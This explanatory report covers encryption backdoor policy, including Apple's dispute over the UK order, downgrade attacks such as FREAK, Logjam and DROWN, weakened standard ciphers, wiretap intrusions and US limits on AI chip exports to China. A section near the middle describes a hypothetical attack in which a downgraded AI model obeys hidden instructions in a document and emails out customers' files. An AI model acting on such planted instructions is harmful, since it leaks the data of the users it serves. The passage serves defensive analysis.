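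"Keys Under Doormats" also objected to the complexity of access mechanisms. A mechanism has to work with every other feature of a product, and each combination can introduce a flaw. Secrecy makes these flaws harder to find, because outside researchers cannot study how the mechanism behaves in use. The Clipper checksum that Blaze defeated is a small example. The NSA is among the world's most experienced designers of ciphers, yet it got a fairly simple enforcement check wrong.

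They also worried about concentrated risk, because stealing the keys that open everyone's messages would expose every user rather than just one. Intruders have since used lawful-access systems for their own spying.

The last objection was about jurisdiction. If Britain can order a company to provide access, China can too, and the company will find it hard to justify honoring only one government's warrants. A journalist in one country may use an app written in a second to talk to a source in a third. *Keys Under Doormats* asked which governments would take part and who would decide, and officials had not agreed on an answer.

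None of this proves that secure access is impossible. Software companies have mostly succeeded in guarding a few extremely dangerous secrets, such as the keys that sign updates for hundreds of millions of phones. But a company controls its own signing keys and uses them rarely and for one purpose, while access keys would have to serve many police forces every day. The experts had a strong argument that broad access adds serious risk, and a weaker one about how much risk a narrow, rarely used system would add.

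### The governments' reply

Officials base their case for government access on the warrant. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports a British government spokesperson's argument that a judge can authorise police to search a house, open a parcel or enter a car, and that "the online world is no different". If a company has designed its service so that it can't produce the data, a valid warrant has no effect. On this view, elected governments and independent judges should decide how far privacy extends, and a company makes that decision for them when it removes its own ability to comply.

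The European Commission makes a similar case. It reports that about 70 percent of popular chat platforms offer end-to-end encryption, in which only the people talking hold the keys, and that 86 percent of the top 13 apps turn it on by default. It also cites an assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency, that criminals increasingly use such apps. These figures show that police often encounter encryption, but not how often it causes an investigation to fail.

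The best early data on that question supported the sceptics. In 2010 American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 reported wiretaps, and it did not prevent them from getting evidence in any of the six. Blaze's explanation was that messages usually exist unencrypted somewhere, on a suspect's phone or a company's server, and that investigators had learned to look there. But these figures leave out locked phones and stored data, and they date from before the big messaging services encrypted everything by default, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

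Governments can also point out that companies already hold keys. Under the standard settings for Apple's iCloud online storage service, the company keeps the keys to users' backups in its data centres and can open the backups in response to a legal demand. Most people accept this, partly because Apple can then help them if they forget a password. So the public can consider a product safe enough even when its provider has access to their data. It is harder to settle whether a government may forbid the company to offer anything safer.

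Some officials have looked for designs that avoid escrow. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat, so nobody would need to store copies of keys. But the company would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, and any government with power over the company could ask it to do the same. Levy and Robinson expected the details of any access scheme to become public, and doubted that criminals would move to other services once they knew about it.

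### Britain's order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that removes most of the company's access to users' iCloud data. When it is on, the encryption keys for backups, photos, notes and stored files exist only on the user's devices. Apple still holds the keys for email, contacts and calendars.

In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had ordered Apple to be able to provide access to data protected by this setting, anywhere in the world. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Keenan and Basri explain in *The Ticker Tape* (2026) that such a notice obliges a company to maintain the means to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The obligation can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The company may not reveal that it has received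 a notice without the Home Secretary's permission.

Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain in February 2025 and challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. The American government also objected because the reported order covered Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Home Office issued another within weeks, according to the Financial Times. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new order covers only UK users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of the changed circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

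These events confirm the experts' warning about jurisdiction, though the problem was milder than they feared. One country tried to set the rules for an ally's citizens and had to back down, but only because that ally was the United States, which had more leverage than a smaller country would have had.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would harm national security. The three judges found that officials had apparently authorised briefings to newspapers about the order, so hostile actors would learn little from confirmation. They kept the notice's content secret and have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. The two sides expect to agree on arrangements for a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

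The government's position is that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has used for years to help the police. That is a fair description for accounts on the standard settings, but Apple has no such ability for accounts with the stronger setting on, and would have to redesign or withdraw the feature to gain it. Apple has partly withdrawn it. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that, on 21 November, new users in Britain could not turn the setting on, while existing users still had it. Apple has told existing users that they will eventually have to turn it off to keep using iCloud, but has set no deadline. The setting remains available outside Britain.

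### The European Union's plans

The EU has so far avoided ordering companies to break encryption. The Commission's June 2025 plan for police access to data included a "technology roadmap" on encryption, due in 2026. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* notes that the Commission gave no sign of proposing a law requiring companies to break encryption. The Commission also plans to fund research to give Europol better decryption tools after 2030, which would not require anything of the people who make encryption.

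A group of up to 15 experts is to help write the roadmap. Its terms of reference, the European Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption*, gave it 12 months to identify ways for police to read data "without undermining cybersecurity". Many security specialists doubt that any such way exists. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, quoted a colleague who described the assignment as "a roadmap for the development of a square that is also round". The criticism applies well to any option that would have companies add new weaknesses, but it is a little unfair to the part of the mandate about forensic tools, which can exploit weaknesses that already exist in a seized phone.

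A separate proposal on child sexual abuse material, which its opponents call Chat Control, originally included scanning of encrypted messages. By late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from it, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). They were still arguing about how far companies may voluntarily scan unencrypted content, and had scheduled more talks for 8 December. An interim law allows such voluntary scanning until April 2028.

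### Applying the four questions

A government can easily require a company to produce readable data when a judge signs a warrant, but it is much harder to specify a design that provides this access. Clipper's designers specified theirs in full detail, which let Blaze find the fault. The British notice is secret, so outside engineers cannot judge whether anyone could carry it out safely. The EU has set conditions for a design that nobody has yet produced.

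How well a government can verify compliance depends on who holds the keys. If the company does, officials can serve a warrant and see whether the data arrives. Clipper instead relied on a chip to enforce government access, but the user had the chip and could experiment on it in private for as long as necessary. Proposals to build remote controls into AI chips face the same difficulty, though a data centre is easier to inspect than a telephone. A hosted AI model is more like iCloud, because its operator can change the service and an inspector can test it.

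An order to a provider can last as long as the provider does business in the country, but it binds only that provider. A British user can encrypt a file before uploading it to iCloud, or keep backups on a disk at home. The order will therefore yield the least evidence against the spies and organised groups that governments cite to justify it. It may still yield useful evidence, because most people never change the default settings and many criminals are no more careful than anyone else.

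The harm falls mainly on people who are not suspected of any wrongdoing. AT&T's customers lost a phone with ordinary DES encryption and were offered one with a government key. New iCloud users in Britain cannot protect their backups from a break-in at Apple or a dishonest employee there as well as users in France can. They lose this protection even if the police never ask for their data.

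## The security damage left by deliberately weakened encryption

When the United States lifted its limit on exported encryption in January 2000, the weak settings stayed in the software. Switching them off could break connections to old computers, and leaving them on seemed harmless. In 2015 and 2016, researchers showed that these settings endangered people whose own computers were set to prefer strong encryption, including many Americans, whose encryption the law had never restricted.

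### How a downgrade attack works

A browser and a web server start each secure connection with a handshake, a short exchange in which they agree on how to encrypt the rest. The browser lists the methods it supports and the server picks one. In the 1990s this let an American server use strong encryption with domestic browsers and export-grade encryption with the others.

The first messages of a handshake travel unencrypted, because the two computers don't yet share a key. In a downgrade attack, someone who controls the network between them, such as the operator of a café's wifi, edits the browser's list of encryption methods so that it contains only a weak one. A server that still supports that method will pick it.

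To detect such editing, each computer ends the handshake by sending a code calculated from the session's secret and all the messages it has seen. The codes won't match if someone has altered a message. But an attacker who breaks the weak encryption quickly enough learns the secret and can forge the codes. The surest protection is for one of the two computers to refuse weak methods, and by 2015 the main browsers no longer offered export-grade encryption.

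Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, found that many browsers would use it anyway. Their attack, FREAK, works against TLS, the successor to Netscape's SSL protocol:

1. The browser asks for an ordinary connection using RSA, the public-key method.
2. The attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA and passes it to the server.
3. The server sends its certificate, which contains a strong key, and a temporary 512-bit key signed with the strong one.
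4. The attacker edits the reply so that the server seems to have agreed to ordinary RSA.
5. The browser should reject the temporary key, which has no place in an ordinary RSA connection. Because of a bug it accepts the key and encrypts the session's secret with it.
6. The attacker, who has factored the 512-bit key, decrypts the secret, forges the final codes, and can then read or change everything the two computers send.

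The bug was in software from Apple, Microsoft and IBM and in OpenSSL, a free encryption library. It affected most mobile browsers and most desktop ones.

Factoring a key takes hours, far too long for a handshake. But creating RSA keys is slow, so many servers made one export key at startup and reused it until they restarted, often days later. An attacker could factor that key once and then attack every vulnerable visitor. The cryptographer Matthew Green reports in *Attack of the week* (2015) that Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania factored several such keys on rented Amazon computers. Each took about 7.5 hours and cost $104. In 1999 the same task had taken more than seven months.

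Scans found that 36.7% of 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates still supported export-grade RSA. These included the websites of the White House, the tax authority and the NSA, and the page where the FBI collects tips from the public. In their demonstration, the researchers showed visitors to the NSA's site an altered page. As Green concedes, the agency had outsourced its website to a commercial host, so this was not really a break-in at the NSA.

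### Logjam and DROWN

FREAK depended on a programming mistake in the browser. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes Logjam, an attack that worked even when both computers followed the TLS standard.

Logjam attacks Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers use to create a shared secret over an open line. They use a public prime number *p* and a public number *g*. One computer picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *gᵃ* is divided by *p*, and the other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each can then calculate the shared secret, which is the remainder when *gᵃᵇ* is divided by *p*. An eavesdropper would have to recover *a* or *b* from the numbers sent, which is extremely slow if *p* is large. Export rules had limited *p* to 512 bits.

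The server signs its Diffie-Hellman numbers, but in the affected versions of TLS the signature did not cover the choice between the normal and the export method. An attacker could therefore ask the server for export-grade numbers and present them to the browser as ordinary ones. The browser did not detect the substitution because the signature was genuine and browsers at the time accepted short primes.

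An attacker could break the numbers in time because most of the work depends only on the prime, and two 512-bit primes served 92% of the popular sites that supported the export method. Adrian and colleagues spent a week preparing for each prime, partly with idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores, and could then break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. Browsers usually give up sooner, but the researchers could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending harmless warnings that reset its timer.

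The third attack, DROWN (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016), worked even when the browser and the website both used modern encryption. It exploited SSLv2, an early version of Netscape's protocol that most browsers had abandoned. Many organisations used one RSA key for several machines, such as a well-maintained web server and an old mail server. If the mail server still accepted SSLv2, an attacker could use it to decrypt connections to the web server.

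The attacker first records about 1,000 modern connections, each containing a secret that the browser encrypted with the shared RSA key. The attacker alters one of these encrypted secrets mathematically and sends it to the old server as the start of a 40-bit export connection. The server decrypts it and replies with a message encrypted under the resulting key. The attacker finds the key's 40 secret bits by trying every possibility, then sends the same altered secret again. The server uses the same 40 bits if the secret was correctly formatted and a new random key if it wasn't. Programmers had added the random key to defeat an attack published in 1998. By comparing the two replies, the attacker learns whether the format was right and, if so, a few bytes of the contents. After some 40,000 connections, the attacker can recover the secret of one of the recorded sessions.

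The full computation took less than eight hours and cost $440 on Amazon's computers. Aviram and colleagues found that 17% of HTTPS servers, which serve encrypted web pages, accepted SSLv2 themselves. In total, 33% were vulnerable, because some servers that didn't accept SSLv2 shared keys with servers that did.

Published percentages for the three attacks often use different denominators, so the table uses the same two for every attack. Its figures for popular sites come from Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*.

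| Attack | Leftover export feature | Share of servers with trusted certificates | Share of popular sites | Cost of the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK (March 2015) | 512-bit RSA keys | 36.7% | 10% | $104 and 7.5 hours per key |
| Logjam (May 2015) | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman primes | 3.4% | 8% | A week per prime, then about 70 seconds per connection |
| DROWN (March 2016) | 40-bit ciphers | 22% | 25% | $440 and under 8 hours per recorded session |

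These figures are shares of servers that an attacker could have exploited. Both FREAK and Logjam also required the attacker to control the network between the visitor and the server, and FREAK worked only if the visitor had a faulty browser. Researchers carried out the attacks as demonstrations, and nobody knows how often anyone else had used them. Software makers quickly fixed the faulty libraries and changed browsers to reject short primes.

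### Weaknesses hidden inside standards

Anyone who read the SSL documentation could see that the export modes had short keys. The weakness was harder to see in some other products from the same period, because their keys seemed long enough but the cipher provided much less security than the key length suggested.

GEA-1 encrypted mobile data on GPRS, which gave many people their first internet connection on a phone. Experts at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed the cipher in 1998 with a 64-bit key and kept the design secret. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the design from an anonymous source, checked it against working phones, and published their analysis in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021). The cipher stores its internal state in three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits. After setup, the first and third registers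 together can hold only 2⁴⁰ different values, instead of the expected 2⁶⁴ or so. An attacker who knows 65 bits of the cipher's output can therefore find the key with about as much work as breaking a 40-bit cipher, using a prepared table of 44.5 gigabytes.

The weakness is a mathematical fact, but it can only be inferred that somebody put it there on purpose. Beierle and colleagues tested this inference by replacing the wiring of the two registers with a million random alternatives, none of which came close to losing as much strength. They also found a motive. ETSI's design report required the cipher to be "generally exportable", and French rules from 1998 eased restrictions on products that someone could break in 2⁴⁰ tries. *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, by a second team, Amzaleg and Dinur, also describes the weakness as "presumably hidden intentionally". The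 inference is strong, though the design report doesn't specify which country's limit the designers had to meet. ETSI's evaluators had called the cipher's protection against eavesdropping adequate.

ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013. Its successor, GEA-2, shows no sign of a planted weakness, but Beierle and colleagues broke it too, using more computation and much more known output from the cipher. After they reported this, ETSI decided that phones should drop GEA-2 as well, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

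TETRA is a 1995 radio standard used by police forces, armed forces and emergency services in more than 100 countries, according to TETRA:BURST, the website of the researchers Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels. Operators of pipelines, railways and power grids also use it. It has four secret ciphers, and the standards body ETSI intended the first, TEA1, for general use worldwide. The three researchers extracted three of the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio and found, in *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), that TEA1 shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which a consumer computer can try in minutes.

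Meijer and colleagues describe the cipher as deliberately weakened, and the public notice of the flaw called it a backdoor. Schneier's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* quotes an ETSI spokesperson, who replied that the findings "do not relate to any backdoors" and that ETSI had written the standards with national security agencies, subject to export controls. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, gave the same explanation in Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He added that the committee had not known about the shortened key until ETSI's cipher designers delivered the algorithm.

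Both sides agree that ETSI weakened the cipher to satisfy export rules, but they disagree about whether to call the weakness a backdoor. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* considers the label debatable, because the flaw is obvious to anyone who sees the algorithm. But it also notes that a plain 32-bit key would have met the same rules without concealing anything. That criticism is more damaging, because a railway that bought radios with an advertised 32-bit key would have known to add its own protection.

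Murgatroyd also argued that 32-bit keys still counted as relatively secure in 1995 and that the flaw allowed eavesdropping at worst, according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023). Both points are weak. The workstations that Damien Doligez used against Netscape's export encryption in August 1995 could have tried every 32-bit key in under an hour and a half. The researchers replied to the second point that TETRA does not authenticate individual messages, so an attacker with the key can also send false ones. False messages are a serious risk when the radio link controls an electrical substation. Companies that run substations could not switch to TEA2, because ETSI reserves it for European emergency services.

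The third hidden weakness concerned Dual EC, a random number generator that the US standards institute NIST approved. Encryption programs need random numbers to choose keys. Dual EC uses two fixed public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. It multiplies *Q* by *s* to produce its output and *P* by *s* to produce the next secret. If whoever chose the points made *P* equal to *d* times *Q* and kept *d*, they could multiply the output *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*, and hence the next secret and all the numbers that follow. About 30 bytes of raw output are enough to do this. According to slides by Green, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicised the problem in 2007. Many cryptographers suspect that the NSA, which helped to write the standard, knows the *d* for the official points, but no public evidence confirms this or rules it out.

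The network company Juniper used Dual EC in its firewalls, which many organisations rely on to encrypt traffic between their offices. CIO reports that Juniper had assured customers this was safe because it had generated its own *Q* and fed the output through a second generator before using it. In December 2015, Juniper announced that unknown attackers had added code to the firewalls' software. According to Maskiewicz in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, the attackers were able to decrypt traffic because they had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one. The second generator should have made this change useless, but the researcher Willem Pinckaers found that a bug made the firewall skip that step and expose Dual EC's raw output.

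Researchers confirmed the changed *Q* and the bug by examining the software. They infer that the attackers knew the matching *d*, since the change would otherwise have had little purpose. Juniper declined to give further details of the break-in. The bug predated the break-in, so whoever chose the original *Q* might also have been able to read the traffic. Dual EC made the attackers' job much easier, because they could replace one constant with another that looked equally random instead of writing a spying program or weakening a cipher.

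### Wiretap systems that intruders used

Telephone companies must be able to tap a customer's line when a court orders it, and their equipment includes functions for this. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used those functions to spy on the Greek government. They planted software in four telephone exchanges that Ericsson had supplied to Vodafone Greece, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007). They tapped the phones of the prime minister, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, senior military and police officers, activists and journalists. Blaze (2007), in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal*, writes that more than a hundred phones were tapped and that investigators had not found the culprit.

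The planted software intercepted calls by taking over the exchange's own lawful-interception capability. Matt Blaze concluded that such functions attract abuse. Diomidis Spinellis, who co-wrote the *Spectrum* article, agrees in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, but also blames Vodafone's severely inadequate record-keeping and procedures. Better logs might have exposed the taps earlier, but they would not have removed the interception function, and an intruder who controls an exchange may also be able to tamper with its logs.

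The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required American carriers to support wiretaps since 1994. In 2024 US agencies disclosed that a hacking group known as Salt Typhoon, which they link to China, had penetrated the carriers' networks. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) counts at least nine American companies and dozens elsewhere, and reports that the hackers breached the systems holding wiretap requests at several of them. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers took records of customers' calls, information about court-ordered surveillance, and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The Record reports that the targets included officials from both 2024 presidential campaigns.

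A list of wiretaps is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it may reveal which of its agents the FBI has identified. An official confirmed that CALEA systems handle orders against suspected foreign agents, but would not tell reporters which national-security systems the hackers had reached (Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024)).

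The public evidence on Salt Typhoon shows that wiretap systems added to what the hackers could steal. That is a narrower claim than the one people often cite the case to prove, that lawful access is a way in for spies. Fortune (2024) reported that officials thought the hackers wanted broad access to Americans' communications. The wiretap systems were one of several things they found inside badly defended networks, whereas in Athens the interception function was the intruders' main tool. Without wiretap systems, the American carriers would still have lost their call records, but not a list of the government's surveillance targets.

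After the intrusions, the agencies advised carriers to use more encryption. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA also requires carriers to secure their networks. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, urged the commission to stand by this reading, but the commission rescinded the ruling that November.

### The mandate and the maintenance

Defenders of the export rules can fairly blame neglect for much of the damage on the web. The law changed in 2000, and the 2006 version of TLS explicitly dropped the export modes. An organisation that had then removed them from all its machines would have faced little risk from FREAK or Logjam. Obsolete software also survives when no government has weakened it. SSLv2 had serious flaws unrelated to its export ciphers, and cryptographers had broken it by 1996, yet six million web servers still accepted it twenty years later.

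FREAK depended on both the law and poor maintenance. Poor maintenance left 512-bit export keys on a third of trusted servers, but the export mode would not have existed without the law. Because both causes were necessary, the blame cannot sensibly be divided into percentages.

The mandate also made maintenance harder. To support 40-bit keys, SSLv2 let a browser send part of the key unencrypted. Because of a bug that went unnoticed from at least 1998 until 2015, OpenSSL also accepted unencrypted key bytes for strong ciphers, where they had no purpose. Aviram and colleagues used this to build a faster version of DROWN that breaks a connection in under a minute on one ordinary processor. The feature it abuses existed only because of the export rules, though the attack itself does not use a weak cipher. OpenSSL's developers meant to disable SSLv2 by default in 2010, but another bug let attackers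 select it anyway, even on servers whose administrators had switched off its ciphers.

Legislators who require a weakness should therefore expect it to remain in some products after the requirement ends. When the American rules changed, exporters could ship strong encryption, but nobody was responsible for removing the weak kind. A rule with a fixed end date and a duty to delete the weak mode might have prevented much of the damage, at least in products that their makers still supported.

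The weaknesses of GEA-1 and TEA1 are much harder to blame on poor maintenance. Both ciphers were weak when they entered service, and because their designs were secret, even a careful customer could not find out. Secrecy probably did more to hide the weakness than to protect users. Meijer and colleagues point out that hostile governments could steal the specification or take a radio apart, while academic researchers faced non-disclosure agreements.

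### When an AI system could suffer the same harm

The downgrade attacks on the web required a component shared by many systems, a weak mode kept for compatibility, and an attacker who could select that mode. All three conditions could also exist in an AI service.

Suppose a law makes an AI company offer some customers a version of its model that has limited knowledge of computer attacks and is also worse at detecting malicious instructions hidden in a document. The law lapses, but thousands of customers' programs still request the weaker version by name, so the company keeps it running. Both versions can open the same customer files. An attacker finds a way to select the weaker version, perhaps by changing a setting or by overloading the stronger version so that the service falls back on the weaker one. The attacker then sends a document with hidden instructions, which the weaker version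 follows, emailing out the files. As with DROWN, customers are exposed if the weaker version can reach their data, even if they never chose to use it.

This attack needs all three conditions, so the company could prevent it by giving each edition separate access to files, retiring the old edition on a fixed date, or letting only the customer's administrator choose between them. These are ordinary precautions, but they could still be neglected. Turning off export-grade RSA was also an ordinary precaution, and many servers left it on.

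AI differs from encryption in ways that make the comparison less alarming. A short key defeats the purpose of a cipher, whereas a model that cannot write attack software can still do most of its other work. The usual harm from a capability limit is the loss of a useful tool, as security teams found when they lost two models under the June 2026 order. The history of weakened encryption is a better guide to built-in weaknesses, such as a compulsory override or a mode with fewer safeguards, than to limits on capability.

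A hosted model is also easier to withdraw, although doing so disrupts the customers who depend on it. Removing export-grade encryption required action by the administrators of millions of servers. Withdrawing a model also ends most of the danger, whereas an eavesdropper who recorded weakly encrypted traffic years ago can still decrypt it once computers are fast enough. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but products that use one don't usually let outsiders choose which version runs, so an attacker would first have to find one that does.

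The danger that Athens illustrates exists even where compatibility is not an issue. If a law required AI data centres to give inspectors a remote connection, or to let officials switch chips off from a distance, an intruder would only have to take over that connection. Operators could reduce the risk by keeping the connection up to date, but they could not remove it, as they could an obsolete cipher, while the law still required it.

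## Performance limits on AI chips sold to China

The current rule most similar to the 40-bit rule is a limit on hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China AI chips above a stated performance. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting Chinese companies' ability to get the computing power they need to develop and deploy frontier AI. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has responded with a series of chips for China that fall just under the performance limit.

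A chip limit is looser than a key-length limit because buyers can combine chips. A company with seven slow chips can do roughly the work of one fast chip, whereas installing more copies of a 40-bit browser didn't strengthen its encryption. The rule therefore makes computing in China more expensive without limiting what anyone there can train.

### Two numbers, then a formula

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The exchange rate matters because thousands of chips have to share intermediate results during a large training run. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so officials had apparently set the thresholds just low enough to cover it.

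The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to lower only one number. About a month after the rule came out, it announced the A800, an A100 whose data transfer rate with other chips was cut to 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 from the faster H100 in the same way. Both chips did the low-precision arithmetic used in AI as fast as the originals.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the exchange rate as a test and relied on two measures of arithmetic. The main one, total processing performance (TPP), has this formula:

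TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that a chip can do at its theoretical peak. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of bits used to store each number. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the bit length makes scores for different number formats comparable. The chip's highest score is the one that counts. Nvidia's H20 does 74 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. The H100 does about 495 trillion, for a score of about 15,800.

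| Chip | TPP | Exchange with other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Sold from 2024, halted for three months in 2025 |
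| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Above the limit for case-by-case licences |

The second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each scoring under 4,800, and left the buyer to connect them. The strictest controls applied to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Milder controls began at a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2.

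The H20 falls outside these restricted ranges. Its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9. Nvidia also made a Chinese edition of the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, to avoid the restrictions. The original has a TPP of about 5,300, and the Chinese edition, the 4090 D, has a TPP of about 4,700.

The formula left out memory. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip must read the model's weights from memory for each word or part of a word. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, reading them once takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 21 on an H100. So the H20 can be faster for a single user, although it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Operators usually answer many users at once, which makes arithmetic matter more, but the H20 was still much better at running models than its score suggested.

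Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to fall just within the limits, she would restrict exports of it the next day. Nvidia's H20, which was such a chip, went on sale in early 2024 and remained available for more than a year.

### What China may buy now

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. The Commerce Department made a much larger change in January 2026, when it began to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both the H200, whose TPP is almost seven times that of the H20, and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP is about 20,900, fall within these limits. The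 government seems to have set the limits to allow these chips, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had adapted its chips to meet the limits already in place.

Under the new policy, a maker may send China at most half the computing power of each product that it sells to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips enter the United States on their way to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff on them.

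Chinese buyers helped draft the conditions. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter received a draft of the security conditions from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, and shared it with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other companies. He then combined their edits and presented their position on a call with several US agencies. The committee's Republican majority, which wrote the summary, is hostile to the sales. The conditions were supposed to protect the United States from some of the customers who were editing them, which makes this different from the common practice of regulators consulting the companies they regulate.

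In July, Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government was holding them back. It let in a limited number in August, but each company had to keep most of its US allowance, which may be as high as 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

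AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Chinese permission to enter the mainland, which buyers needed in addition to an American licence. Running together at 40% of their peak speed, these chips could do 10²⁶ operations in about five days. Such a cluster would be hard to build, but the calculation shows how far the American limit had moved.

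### Smuggled servers

Smugglers bring faster chips, such as the B200, into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That wide range shows how hard it is to verify compliance. Officials know how many chips Nvidia sells but lose track of them after the first buyer. At the time, the Commerce Department had a single export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

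On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors added a third defendant, a Chinese businessman, to a case about servers worth roughly $2.5 billion. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 50,000 chips. *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chips included B200s and H200s, and that one defendant co-founded the American company that built the servers. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the new defendant used his companies as a front for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military.

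American officials inspected the servers' supposed location, but prosecutors say the group had already sent the real machines to China and showed the inspectors replicas, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). One defendant is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives, so no court has tested these claims. If they are true, inspectors can be fooled when they check that a box is present but not that the chips inside it work.

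By then, Megaspeed had become a political scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and two congressional committees wanted to know whether it had affected Nvidia's vigilance. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

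For years Huang had said he was certain that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China. When House members questioned him for almost twelve hours on 1 December, he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he declined to appear on 17 December.

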